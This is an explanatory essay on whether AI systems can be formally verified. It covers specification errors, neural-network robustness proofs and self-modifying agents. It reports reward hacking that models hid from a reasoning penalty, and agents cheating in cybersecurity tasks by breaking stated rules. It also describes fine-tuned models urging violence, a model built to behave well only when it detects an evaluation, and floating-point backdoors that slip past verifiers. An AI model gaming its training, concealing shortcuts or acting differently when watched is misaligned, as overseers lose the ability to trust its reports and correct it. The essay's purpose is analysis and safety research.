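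Priya and colleagues adapted all the proofs for a second tool, SeaHorn, and most of them for a third. They reported no new bugs in the library, but found one function that broke C's rules about memory access, with unknown effects in practice. They also found six errors in the specifications, and at least three of those errors had been there for two years or more.

One of the six concerned a function that multiplies two 64-bit numbers and reports an error if the product is too large to store. When the function reported an error, the unit proof checked that the sum of the numbers was too large, when it should have checked the product. If both numbers are 2^32, their product is 2^64, which doesn't fit, but their sum is 2^33, which does, so a correct function would fail the check. CBMC was slow on this problem, so the engineers had restricted one of the numbers to either 0 or the largest possible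 value. The check succeeds for both, so nobody noticed the mistake. SeaHorn was fast enough to run without the restriction, and it found a counterexample.

Amazon replaced the faulty check with CBMC's built-in overflow test. But when engineers prepare the library for CBMC, the multiplication function uses the same test. The corrected proof therefore compares the test with itself and doesn't check the code that customers run.

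Another error was in the definition of a valid byte buffer, a block of memory with a *capacity* (the bytes reserved) and a *length* (the bytes in use). The definition required memory only for the bytes in use, so a buffer with a stated capacity of 100 bytes, a length of 0 and no memory would have been valid. Ordinary tests didn't catch the error because every correct buffer also met the weaker definition.

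Priya and colleagues found the buffer error indirectly. They had assumed that a program's requests for memory always succeed, and vacuity detection showed that some checks had become unreachable. When they allowed requests to fail, one of the proofs failed, and the counterexample led them to the definition. After they reported the error, Amazon reviewed all its CBMC proofs and fixed many similar problems.

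Vacuity detection also found a check that never ran because its condition used "and" instead of "or". In a simplified version, the check ran only if a number *a* was both less than *b* − 5 and at least *b* + 5. A coverage report, which lists the lines that no run reaches, had already shown the problem, but people seem to have overlooked it, perhaps because many lines are unreachable for good reasons.

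Three of the six errors found in the 169 proofs were in shared code that more than one proof could use. Priya and colleagues describe their methods as far from complete and don't know how many errors remain. The code itself held up well, as it did in the other searches of verified software. As with CompCert, a weak specification may do no harm until someone changes the code.

### Wishes and objectives

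AI developers also have to specify what they want, through objectives and rules. Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. In the essay's example, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The device can't take instructions in English, so you set it to favour futures in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main then explodes and hurls her body into the air, which meets the condition you set but doesn't save her.

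The device produces the explosion without malice, because it selects futures by distance and the explosion scores very well on that measure. You could add that she must survive, but she might then have terrible injuries, and each further condition leaves others unstated. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish to such a device is safe unless it includes everything the wisher values.

The Outcome Pump poses the same problem as Smith's refrigerator, but with a far more capable supplier. A real supplier has common sense and no reason to build a refrigerator that fires projectiles, while the Outcome Pump considers every possible future. The more possibilities a system searches, the more likely it is to find one that meets the specification but that nobody wanted. The argument is much weaker for systems that can do very little. For example, the specification for binary search omits almost everything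 people value, but this is harmless because the program can only return a number.

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, claims that no finite specification can fully capture a concept like harm. The inequality from information theory behind this claim shows only that a specification can't contain more information about harm than there is. To conclude that it must contain less, Young also assumes that harm is ambiguous in a way no specification can resolve.

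Unlike the Outcome Pump, current language models understand English. If someone asked one to get their mother out of a burning building, it would infer that they didn't want an explosion. But developers train these models partly by scoring their work, and a score is a specification too. Models sometimes find a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

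*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the notes it makes before answering. The run was small and not part of any released model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of its hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes.

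If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while openly mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. Something other than the penalty may have caused the increase in hacking. But the penalty probably caused the fall in mentions, because mentions stayed roughly constant in a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

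The penalty had the same flaw as the two-line sorting specification. Google wanted fewer shortcuts, but a model could reduce the penalty by writing less about them. A weak formal specification can be harmless for years, as Amazon's was, because a programmer who knows what sorting is for is unlikely to write a program that always returns an empty list. Training is much more likely to produce a model that exploits such a flaw, because it adjusts the model according to its scores, regardless of what the developers meant. Google could see the problem because it used a familiar remedy, a second, independent measure of hacking based on the solutions themselves.

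Cheating by AI agents is often a different sort of failure, in which the agent breaks a rule that people had stated. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models cybersecurity tasks that require finding a hidden piece of text within set limits. It counts a shortcut as cheating if the rules ban it or it falls outside the task's scope. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026), GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%.

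If the rules plainly banned an action, a better specification would not have helped. In Jackson and Zave's notation, the program P failed to satisfy the specification S. Actions outside the task's scope are less clear, because the limits may have been ambiguous. When AISI asked the models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. They often described it as allowed, and AISI thinks they may sometimes have genuinely misunderstood.

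When a model breaks a clear rule, the cause may be a specification error in its training objective rather than in its instructions. If training rewarded shortcuts, the model may keep taking them even where the rules forbid them. Proving that a model never cheats would require a formal definition of cheating, which would need the same checks as any other specification.

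## Can the behaviour of a trained neural network be verified?

Bentley chose every line of his binary search, including the faulty one, whereas the developers of a neural network choose its structure, its training data and an objective. A training procedure then adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called *weights* or *parameters*, until the network scores well on that objective. The code that runs the finished network is short, since it mostly multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results. The network's behaviour depends almost entirely on the weights, and nobody can say what most of them are for.

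The network's initial specification includes the training data, objective and training procedure. Together with some random choices, these determine the weights. Anyone with enough computers can therefore find out what a training run produces by carrying it out, but predicting the result beforehand is much harder.

### Insecure code and its side effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a smaller set of data. The data showed an assistant writing code with security holes. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to get money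 quickly, and argued for wiping out humanity.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but presented as educational. The educational version used nearly the same code, so someone who inspected only the code could not have told which data set would produce a dangerous model.

The measured size of the effect depends on which questions are asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original misalignment rate of 20% came from eight questions picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it consistently, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They asked one of these, DeepSeek-V3.1, to complete the sentence "If someone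 betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". It wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described tracking the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

They also found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the new skill. They conclude that developers can avoid emergent misalignment with proper training practices. But they found the safe stopping points by testing saved versions of each model for misalignment, which a developer would probably not do without already knowing about the problem.

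Nobody has settled why fine-tuning can make a model broadly misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a pattern of internal activity that the model had before fine-tuning. Suppressing the pattern throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original model produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. This is strong evidence that the pattern matters in that model. But Domingues and colleagues observe that researchers have tested the competing explanations on different models and data, so the results are hard to compare. Other experiments have produced the effect with data as innocuous as aesthetic preferences. For now, researchers can measure a data set's effect on a model much better than they can predict it.

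### Small changes to an input

Once training ends, a neural network is a fixed mathematical function, so people can prove things about it as they can about any other program. The proof doesn't have to explain how the network got its weights.

The property they have studied most is *local robustness*. Image classifiers sometimes change their answer when someone alters an image too slightly for a person to notice. A network is locally robust at an input *x*\* if no such change within a chosen limit ε affects its answer:

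for every *x* in which each number differs from the one in *x*\* by at most ε, label(*x*) = label(*x*\*)

Here is a network small enough to verify by hand. It has two inputs and two *neurons*. Each neuron computes a sum and replaces a negative result with 0.

```
h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 - x2)
score = h1 - h2
```

Suppose a positive score means "stop sign". For the input (3, 1), the neurons give 4 and 2, so the score is 2. To prove robustness, replace each input with the whole range of values it may take, and work out the range of each later result:

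| | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2.6 to 3.4 | 2.4 to 3.6 |
| x2 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| h1 | 3.2 to 4.8 | 2.8 to 5.2 |
| h2 | 1.2 to 2.8 | 0.8 to 3.2 |
| score | 0.4 to 3.6 | −0.4 to 4.4 |

The score can't be lower than the lowest h1 minus the highest h2. With ε = 0.4 this bound is still positive, so the answer is "stop sign" for all of the infinitely many inputs in that range. With ε = 0.6 the calculation is inconclusive, even though the network is robust there too, because it bounds h1 and h2 separately. The lowest h1 requires x1 to be 2.4 and the highest h2 requires it to be 3.6, so no single input produces both.

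Splitting the range of x1 solves this. The score is at least 2.8 − 2.6 = 0.2 when x1 is between 2.4 and 3.0, and at least 3.4 − 3.2 = 0.2 when x1 is between 3.0 and 3.6. The best verifiers work in much the same way, but they use tighter bounds and split only where necessary.

In a large network, the splitting can produce too many cases to check. A neuron whose sum might be positive or negative has two cases, so *n* such neurons can have 2^*n* combinations. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of networks like this is *NP-complete*. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding out whether one exists is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

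The proof is a reduction from 3-SAT. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes test networks built from such a reduction. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). A rule such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*" can become the neuron max(0, *c* − *a* − *b*), which is 1 if the variables break the rule and 0 if they keep it. An input such as 0.5 is neither true nor false, so two more neurons for each variable compute max(0, *a*) − 2 × max(0, *a* − 0.5), which is 0 only when *a* is 0 or 1. The network adds up the rule neurons and, separately, the results of these checks. Some input makes both totals zero exactly when some setting of the variables satisfies every rule.

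The problem is still NP-complete, but since the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted in October 2026, this reduction can't be used to argue that some networks take exponential time to verify.

### What verifiers can handle

In the 2026 competition, 13 verifiers tried to settle 3,373 questions about networks with between about 100 and 138 million parameters. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, and gave one incorrect result. In second place, with 3,108 and no incorrect results, was Vibecheck, which its developers had created in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code. These examples show the range:

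| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice meets set conditions over ranges of flight data |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence doesn't change its class |
| Small image transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to an image don't change its class |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 input values don't change the class |

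Verification of the aircraft networks has improved considerably. Verifiers originally took anywhere from seconds to days on each question, and some never finished, whereas the competition allowed 116 seconds.

But a high score in the competition doesn't mean that most networks are robust or easy to verify. The organizers report that one image classifier, trained specially to make proofs possible, classified 83.54% of test images correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66.04% of the test images that the classifier was right and would stay right if each colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. A similar network trained to withstand changes of 8 steps classified 57.19% correctly, with proofs for 35.49%. Each proof covers only small changes to one image, so a new image needs a new proof.

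The sentence classifiers are the closest the competition came to verifying a chatbot. One recognizes when people ask whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network then classifies them. The proof covers a box around the numbers for a sentence and some of its rewordings. It doesn't cover the language model, and another rewording might fall outside the box.

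Nobody can yet verify a whole language model like this. Ladner and Althoff (2026) say in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that the verifiers do not scale to a full model, even though the models they studied had at most about two billion parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports proofs about individual attention layers in GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. Attention layers are the parts of the model that combine information from different words.

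Another difficulty with text is the number of possible inputs. If a model can read 50,000 different *tokens* (roughly, pieces of words), there are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier which can only try inputs and look at the outputs would, in the worst case, have to try them all. A proof has to use the model's internal structure or concern a set of texts with a compact description. A huge number of cases is no obstacle if someone finds the right invariant, as with the 300-bit counter, but nobody knows what the invariant would be here.

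### Rounding errors

The proof about the two-neuron network treats its inputs as exact real numbers. Computers usually store *floating-point* numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and they round after each operation. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. The result is 1 with 64-bit numbers but 0 with 32-bit numbers, because 2^24 + 1 has too many digits for the 32-bit format and is rounded to 2^24.

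Attackers can exploit the difference. Jia and Rinard found inputs that a network misclassified even though a verifier had declared it robust there (*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, 2020). In 2021, Zombori and colleagues used rounding errors in a verifier's calculations to hide a *backdoor*, a mechanism that switches a network to different behaviour.

Many verifiers now allow for their own rounding errors. Szász and colleagues showed that this isn't enough, because these verifiers put bounds on the exact result, while users get the rounded one. They took a network that recognizes handwritten digits and added a neuron that computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, whose result depends on the floating-point precision, and used it to control a backdoor. The network then classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at another. All ten verifier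 configurations they tested missed a backdoor of this kind.

The order of additions also affects the result. Adding 512 copies of 1/256 one at a time, then adding 2^24 and subtracting it again, gives 2. Starting with 2^24, adding the 512 copies one at a time and then subtracting 2^24 gives 0, because each small addition is lost to rounding. The software that runs a network sets the order, which can depend on the processor and on how many images are handled at once. A backdoor based on this sum was active on one graphics processor when the software handled images one at a time, but not when it handled ten together. The backdoor did not appear in six of the ten configurations.

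Szász and colleagues built these networks to make a verifier give wrong results. In an ordinary network, rounding would probably change the answer only when two classes have almost equal scores. Even so, the competition's organizers needed special rules for counterexamples so close to the boundary that their validity depends on the software.

Bentley's proof had the same gap, since it was about mathematical integers and the program used 32-bit ones. The remedy is also similar. If developers fix the precision and order of every sum, a verifier can follow the same steps and bound the rounded result. The guarantee then holds only on systems that do the arithmetic in exactly that way, so this requirement becomes one of its environment assumptions.

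### Extracting a program, or explaining the network

Another approach is to find out what a network has learned and prove something about it. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) described a small example he worked out with Ziming Liu. They trained a network to add binary numbers, then used an automatic tool to analyse the network and produce a Python program that adds in the same way, digit by digit with carrying. They proved in Dafny that the program adds any numbers correctly, including numbers far outside the training data.

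The proof covers only the program, so the network could still be wrong on some numbers. This doesn't matter if people use the program instead of the network. But addition suits the method unusually well, because a few lines of code can do everything the network does and everyone agrees on the right answers. Tegmark suggested that most of a large language model's parameters store facts rather than algorithms, and that people might one day separate out the algorithms and prove things about them.

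In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues kept the network and used an explanation of how it works to shorten the proof. They trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million (64^4) possible inputs, so they could prove each network's exact accuracy by trying every one. Accuracy averaged 99.92% across the networks, and each of these brute-force proofs took about 2^47 operations.

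They examined the weights and found that the network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies the number it attends to most. The order of the numbers has little effect. Using part of this explanation, they could check only the sequences with at most three different numbers and deduce a bound for the rest. This proof took about 2^25 operations, four million times fewer than checking every sequence, and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. A proof that used more of the explanation took about 2^21 operations, but guaranteed only 70.2%.

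The guarantee gets weaker because the explanation leaves out many small effects that look like noise. In practice these mostly cancel out, but a proof can't rely on this without an argument for it. The proof therefore has to allow for the worst possible combined effect, which grows quickly with the number of parts of the network involved. Gross and colleagues regard this as a key obstacle to proofs about larger models.

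*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate proofs about a network's behaviour without writing each by hand, and applies it to a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The bounds these proofs give are meaningful for a single layer of one type, but too weak to guarantee anything about the whole model.

These guarantees are also about averages, so they are not safety properties. A network that is right on at least 95.3% of the 16.8 million inputs could still be wrong on nearly 800,000 of them. If its task were to avoid a disaster, a single error might cause one.

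An explanation itself can also be unreliable. To interpret a language model, researchers often train a simpler stand-in for part of it and check which of the stand-in's features are active. In an example from Ladner and Althoff, the active features for a request about growing a dangerous microbe concerned pathogens. After a small change of wording, they concerned workplace culture, so an auditor relying on them would have let the request through. Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how far a stand-in can differ from the part it replaces, and a new training method reduced the limit for one such stand-in in GPT-2 by about 90%. But they could guarantee only that two or three of its 20 most active features would stay in the top 20 when someone replaced words with synonyms, though more might. This may be partly due to the model itself, since replacing a single word changed its prediction of the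 next token 21% of the time.

### No formula for harm

Even if these methods worked on the largest models, someone would still have to write down what to prove. Local robustness is easy to state because it only compares a network's answers with one another, not with the correct answers, so a network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust.

People might want to prove that a chatbot never produces harmful output, but nobody has a formula for "harmful". *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) says that mathematicians have not adequately described changes in wording and meaning, which robustness for text would require. Developers could train a second network to recognize harmful text and try to prove that the chatbot never writes anything the second network would flag. This would establish what Smith called relative consistency, here between two networks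 that nobody fully understands.

Without a formula, developers rely mostly on tests. Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that no finite set of tests can establish that a system is *aligned*, meaning that it would behave as intended in every situation. In the argument, a system's response depends on the conversation so far and on a signal that may reveal whether the system is being tested. Two systems are indistinguishable under a set of tests if each possible record of results is as likely for one system as for the other.

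An aligned system A could have a counterpart B that acts exactly like A whenever the signal indicates a test and pursues some other aim the rest of the time. If the signal is reliable, A and B produce the same test results, however many tests there are. A perfect record therefore shows only that a system behaves well when tested. To show that a system like B can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. It complied perfectly when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation, but its behaviour changed when the prompt only implied one.

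The theorem follows almost immediately from its assumptions. Testing ordinary programs has a similar limit, since a finite set of tests can't rule out a binary search that fails on one untested array. More random tests would make that fault more likely to be found, whereas more tests of B reveal nothing as long as B can recognize them. If evaluators could make tests indistinguishable from ordinary use, the signal would carry no information and this argument would no longer apply.

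Santos-Grueiro recommends that evaluators also look at what happens inside a system. This could distinguish A from B in principle, but the stand-ins that Ladner and Althoff studied are not yet reliable enough for this.

The theorem does not show how often training produces anything like B. Research on emergent misalignment suggests that it can happen unintentionally. According to Domingues and colleagues, some attempts to remove emergent misalignment only hide it, so the models pass the standard evaluations but misbehave when a prompt contains the right trigger.

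## Does a proof still hold after a program rewrites itself?

A proof covers a program as it stands, so people who change a verified program have to repair its proof too. An AI system might change its own code or build successors too often, or in ways too complicated, for its designers to inspect every version. The natural solution is to require each version to prove its successor safe before handing over control, so that the designers have to verify only the first version. If each version also passes this requirement on to the next, every later version should be safe, much as a loop invariant holds after every pass through the loop.

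### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, turned this idea into a formal design. A *Gödel machine* starts with an ordinary program for its task and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its surroundings, its own initial code and a *utility function*, which measures how well things go over the machine's lifetime. The searcher looks for a new program together with a proof of this statement:

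utility of switching to the new program now > utility of continuing with the present one

When it finds such a pair, the machine switches. The new program may replace anything in the old one, including the proof searcher.

"Continuing" includes any better rewrites that the searcher would find later, so the machine doesn't take a small improvement when waiting would be better. The utility also covers the rest of the machine's life, so the proof has to account for any rewrites the new program later makes. From this, Schmidhuber derives a theorem that every switch is the best choice available, assuming that the axioms are consistent, though strictly they have to be true. A false axiom about the hardware could be consistent with the others and still let the machine "prove" that a harmful rewrite is useful.

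The machine must also pass up any improvement that it can't prove useful. Schmidhuber isn't worried by this, because he thinks people can't do much without a proof either. But people routinely improve programs based on tests, so the restriction could rule out many useful changes.

Some useful rewrites have short proofs. Suppose the machine earns the highest possible reward by repeatedly pressing a lever, but its initial program begins with a long set-up phase that earns nothing. It can easily prove that it should skip the set-up and start pressing. Schmidhuber thinks it may be just as easy to prove that the machine should double the speed of part of its proof searcher, since the change takes hardly any time.

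### The Löbian obstacle

The second proof is harder than it looks, because a faster searcher will find proofs that the present one would never have reached, and the machine will rewrite itself based on them. To show that the speed-up is an improvement, the machine has to show that all those later rewrites will be good, without identifying them in advance. The obvious argument is that the new version will only make rewrites it has proved useful, and that whatever it proves is true. The lever rewrite doesn't need this argument, because the new program only presses the lever and never proves anything.

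In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff published work on *tiling agents*, systems that can approve successors built like themselves. They found that a system can't use the obvious argument to approve a successor that reasons from the same axioms. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares explain the difficulty using a simpler design than Schmidhuber's. Their agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that nobody fully trusts. This component may propose another action, but it must supply a proof, in some theory T, that the action is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the action only if the proof is valid.

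The designers can argue that this agent always does at least as well as its default. Either it takes the default, or T proves that its action is at least as good, and they believe that what T proves is true. Now suppose the agent wants to build a successor of the same design and justify it by the same argument. If the agent had one of the successor's proofs in front of it, it could check that proof and accept the conclusion. But it has to approve the successor before the successor has found any proofs. So it needs T to prove the following for every statement X that the successor might rely on:

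if T proves X, then X

*Löb's theorem*, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, implies that T can prove this only when it also proves X itself. The theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves X, then X". Add the axiom "X is false" to T, and call the result T*.
2. T* proves that T does not prove X, because otherwise X would be true.
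3. If T* contained a contradiction, then T could prove X by assuming that X is false and deriving the contradiction. Since T does not prove X, T* must be consistent. This reasoning is simple enough to carry out inside T*.
4. So T* proves its own consistency. By Gödel's result, T* is inconsistent.
5. That means T can derive a contradiction from "X is false", so T proves X.

If T proves "if T proves X, then X" for every X, it therefore proves every X, including 0 = 1. Limiting X to statements about the successor's actions doesn't help, because T would then prove that every possible action is at least as good as the default, and the agent would approve anything.

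The mistake also has an informal version, which Fallenstein and Soares call the *procrastination paradox*. An agent wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, then at the next step it will either press it or have found a good argument that the button will still get pressed. Either way the button gets pressed, so there is no need to press it now. At the next step the agent is in the same position and reasons the same way, so it never presses the button.

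An agent that reasons in ZFC, the usual axioms of mathematics, avoids this mistake. It can't prove that its successor's arguments are sound, so it presses the button. For the same reason, it can't justify even obviously harmless rewrites this way. Any repair has to allow harmless rewrites without bringing back the procrastination.

### Weaker theories and other repairs

The simplest fix is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T0 be ZFC, let T1 be T0 plus the axioms that whatever T0 proves is true, let T2 extend T1 in the same way, and so on. An agent that reasons in T7 can approve a successor that reasons in T6, which can approve one that reasons in T5. After seven rewrites the system reaches T0 and can't justify another in this way.

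Starting at T1,000,000 would allow a million rewrites, which might be plenty in practice. Combining all these theories into one lets the first version wait until the rewrite to choose its successor's number, but it still has to choose one. Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory because each version would have to reason from weaker axioms than the one before, even though it might be far more capable.

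They think another repair is more promising. It uses an infinite sequence of theories, each of which proves that the next one's conclusions are true, so the system never runs out of theories. This works only for safety properties, which are claims such as "at every time *t*, the AI has not destroyed the world by time *t*" that a computer could check for any given *t*. "Someone will eventually press the button" is a liveness property, so the repair doesn't cover it, and the procrastination argument fails.

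An agent that could only prove safety properties might never get anything done. Fallenstein and Soares address this by discounting later rewards on a fixed schedule. After enough time, the remaining rewards can make only a tiny difference, so a comparison of two plans can be restated as a claim about finite stretches of time. The discount works rather like the deadline that turns "binary search eventually returns" into a safety property.

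One of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's proposals was *parametric polymorphism*, which leaves the theory's number unspecified. *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* explains that the agent never learns how large this number is, so it can always approve another agent of the same kind.

Other researchers have tried replacing proofs with probabilities. An early system by Paul Christiano and colleagues allowed the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch more positive results for agents that maximize expected utility and follow the plan they would have chosen before making any observations. Löb's theorem doesn't stop such agents from trusting their successors, because they don't have to prove that their successors' conclusions are true.

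But these results assume that the agent knows exactly which option its future self will rate highest, and a real agent would not be so close to logically omniscient. *Tiling Without Omniscience* shows that if this knowledge is slightly wrong, the final guarantee gets worse by the same amount as the error. The agent may still prefer to change itself into something different unless the error shrinks towards zero as the agent learns.

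All these repairs assume that the system may rewrite the part that does the checking. A reader commenting on *Seeking collaborators*, a post about this research, asks whether such rewriting is necessary, since an AI might become very powerful while one level of its learning algorithm stayed fixed. MIRI similarly suggests that designers might make only the top control layer of an early system simple enough for proofs.

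A fixed checker avoids the Löbian obstacle if the designers choose the property carefully. Suppose it installs a new version only with a proof that this version will do no harm *until the checker replaces it* and will not tamper with the checker. The proof doesn't have to cover later versions or their reasoning. The designers, who believe that T proves only true things, can conclude from outside the system that the whole sequence is safe. But they have to make sure that no version can bypass the checker, for instance by building a successor on another computer. The checker also has to handle proofs about versions far more complicated than the first, though checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one.

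### Does Rice's theorem apply to the next version?

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that nobody can certify a general AI as safe once and for all if it keeps modifying itself. The first part, on fixed systems, relies on Rice's theorem and related results, which rule out a method that works for every program but not a proof about a particular one.

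The second part is about self-modification, which Gumbau Mezquita represents as a rule that turns any program into its next version. The main theorem makes three assumptions:

- What the next version does depends only on what the present one does, not on how its code is written.
- A program that never answers anything counts as unsafe, and its next version is unsafe too.
- The rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

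Under these assumptions, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the rewrite leaves its status, safe or unsafe, unchanged. This is Rice's theorem applied to the property of keeping the same status.

Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that even when a program is *known* to be safe, no algorithm can determine whether its next version will be. This doesn't follow. In the paper's own example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the rewrite removes its answers to every input except 0. This makes every safe program unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right about all of them. The theorem is hard to avoid only for programs whose safety was not already known.

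A small counterexample refutes the paper's further conclusion that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. In this example, a program is safe if it answers every input with an even number. The rewrite adds 2 to all of a program's answers, unless the program answers 0 to the input 0, in which case it adds 1 to all of them. This rule satisfies the three assumptions, because a program that always answers 0 becomes one that always answers 1. But a program that always answers 2 becomes one that always answers 4, then 6, then 8. Its behaviour changes at every rewrite, and a two-line proof shows that it stays safe for ever.

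Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because a weaker supervisor would miss some violations and one powerful enough to catch them all would itself need supervision. The case against weaker supervisors assumes that they can only watch the system's behaviour on a limited set of inputs. This is true of testing, and Gumbau Mezquita shows how a changing system could pass a known, finite set of tests at every stage and still misbehave on other inputs. But a proof checker can confirm a claim about every input to a program much more complicated than itself.

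The paper does identify a practical danger: a new version may start acting before anyone has finished checking it. Making the new version wait until the check is finished would prevent this. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that the main theorem may not apply if designers allow only a small, fixed set of changes, though this would limit how far the system could improve itself.

### A thousand rewrites

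Suppose designers settle for strong evidence instead of proof, and each rewrite has a 0.1% chance of making the system unsafe, independently of the others. The chance that 1,000 rewrites all keep the system safe is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. For 10,000 rewrites, it is less than 1 in 20,000. To have a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 rewrites safely, the designers would need to reduce the risk per rewrite to about 1 in 100,000.

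Real failures would probably not be independent. If a rewrite damaged the system's ability to check its successors, later failures would become more likely. But people might notice a faulty version and restore the previous one before it did much harm.

Yudkowsky hoped that proofs would prevent this build-up of risk. In a 2005 mailing-list comment that MIRI reproduces, he wrote that if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. He had in mind the proofs engineers use for processor designs, in which people choose the intermediate results and a machine checks every step. He did not claim such proofs are certain, since the axioms might be inconsistent.

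A valid rule of inference never leads from true statements to a false one so, unlike a chain of plausible arguments, a proof doesn't become less reliable as it gets longer. If 1,000 rewrites all rest on the same axioms, and there is a 0.1% chance that something is wrong with those axioms, the chance that all the rewrites are sound is still 99.9%.

The comparison leaves out errors outside the steps, such as a false axiom, a memory fault or a bug in the checker. A system that tries enormous numbers of proofs has more chances to hit such a bug. If the property that each version proves is not what the designers wanted, every later version inherits the mistake.

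Some of these risks do accumulate. If a rewrite moves the system to a new kind of processor, its proof needs new axioms about that processor, and they may be wrong. If each of 1,000 rewrites adds an assumption with an independent 0.01% chance of being false, the chance that all of them are true is about 90%. A rewrite that changes the program but not the hardware, the checker or the property adds no new assumptions of this sort.

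## Can an AI be proved safe in the physical world?

A checker that approves each new version of an AI needs a definition of harm, and the harms that worry people most are physical, such as injuries to people and damage to power grids. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose extending proofs to cover these harms. They want powerful AI systems, and the equipment such systems could misuse, to act only if there is a proof that the action follows agreed rules.

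The proposal extends proof-carrying code to hardware. A graphics processor would run only programs that came with a valid proof. A drone would not take off, and a DNA synthesis machine would not start, without one. If terrorists asked an AI to design a virus, hired a laboratory to make its DNA, and used drones to spread it, at each stage they would have to get past a device that requires a proof.

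Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. One program that can check proofs in standard mathematics is only 300 lines long, so people could let an AI they don't trust write the proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect to verify large neural networks. They think networks will discover useful algorithms and turn them into ordinary code with proofs, and that this code will run in place of the networks. They would protect nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, then the chips that run AI and the factories that make them.

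They also argue that no other approach can guarantee control, because a system with no proof of safety very probably has a weakness that a hostile AI will find. Omohundro has supported this with Gödel's completeness theorem, which he takes to mean that every safe system has a proof of its safety. But the theorem covers only statements that hold in every mathematical structure satisfying the axioms. For example, a program that does harm only if the 748-state machine finds a contradiction in ZF is safe if ZF is consistent, but nobody can prove it safe from the ZF axioms. It is still good advice to build systems whose safety people can prove.

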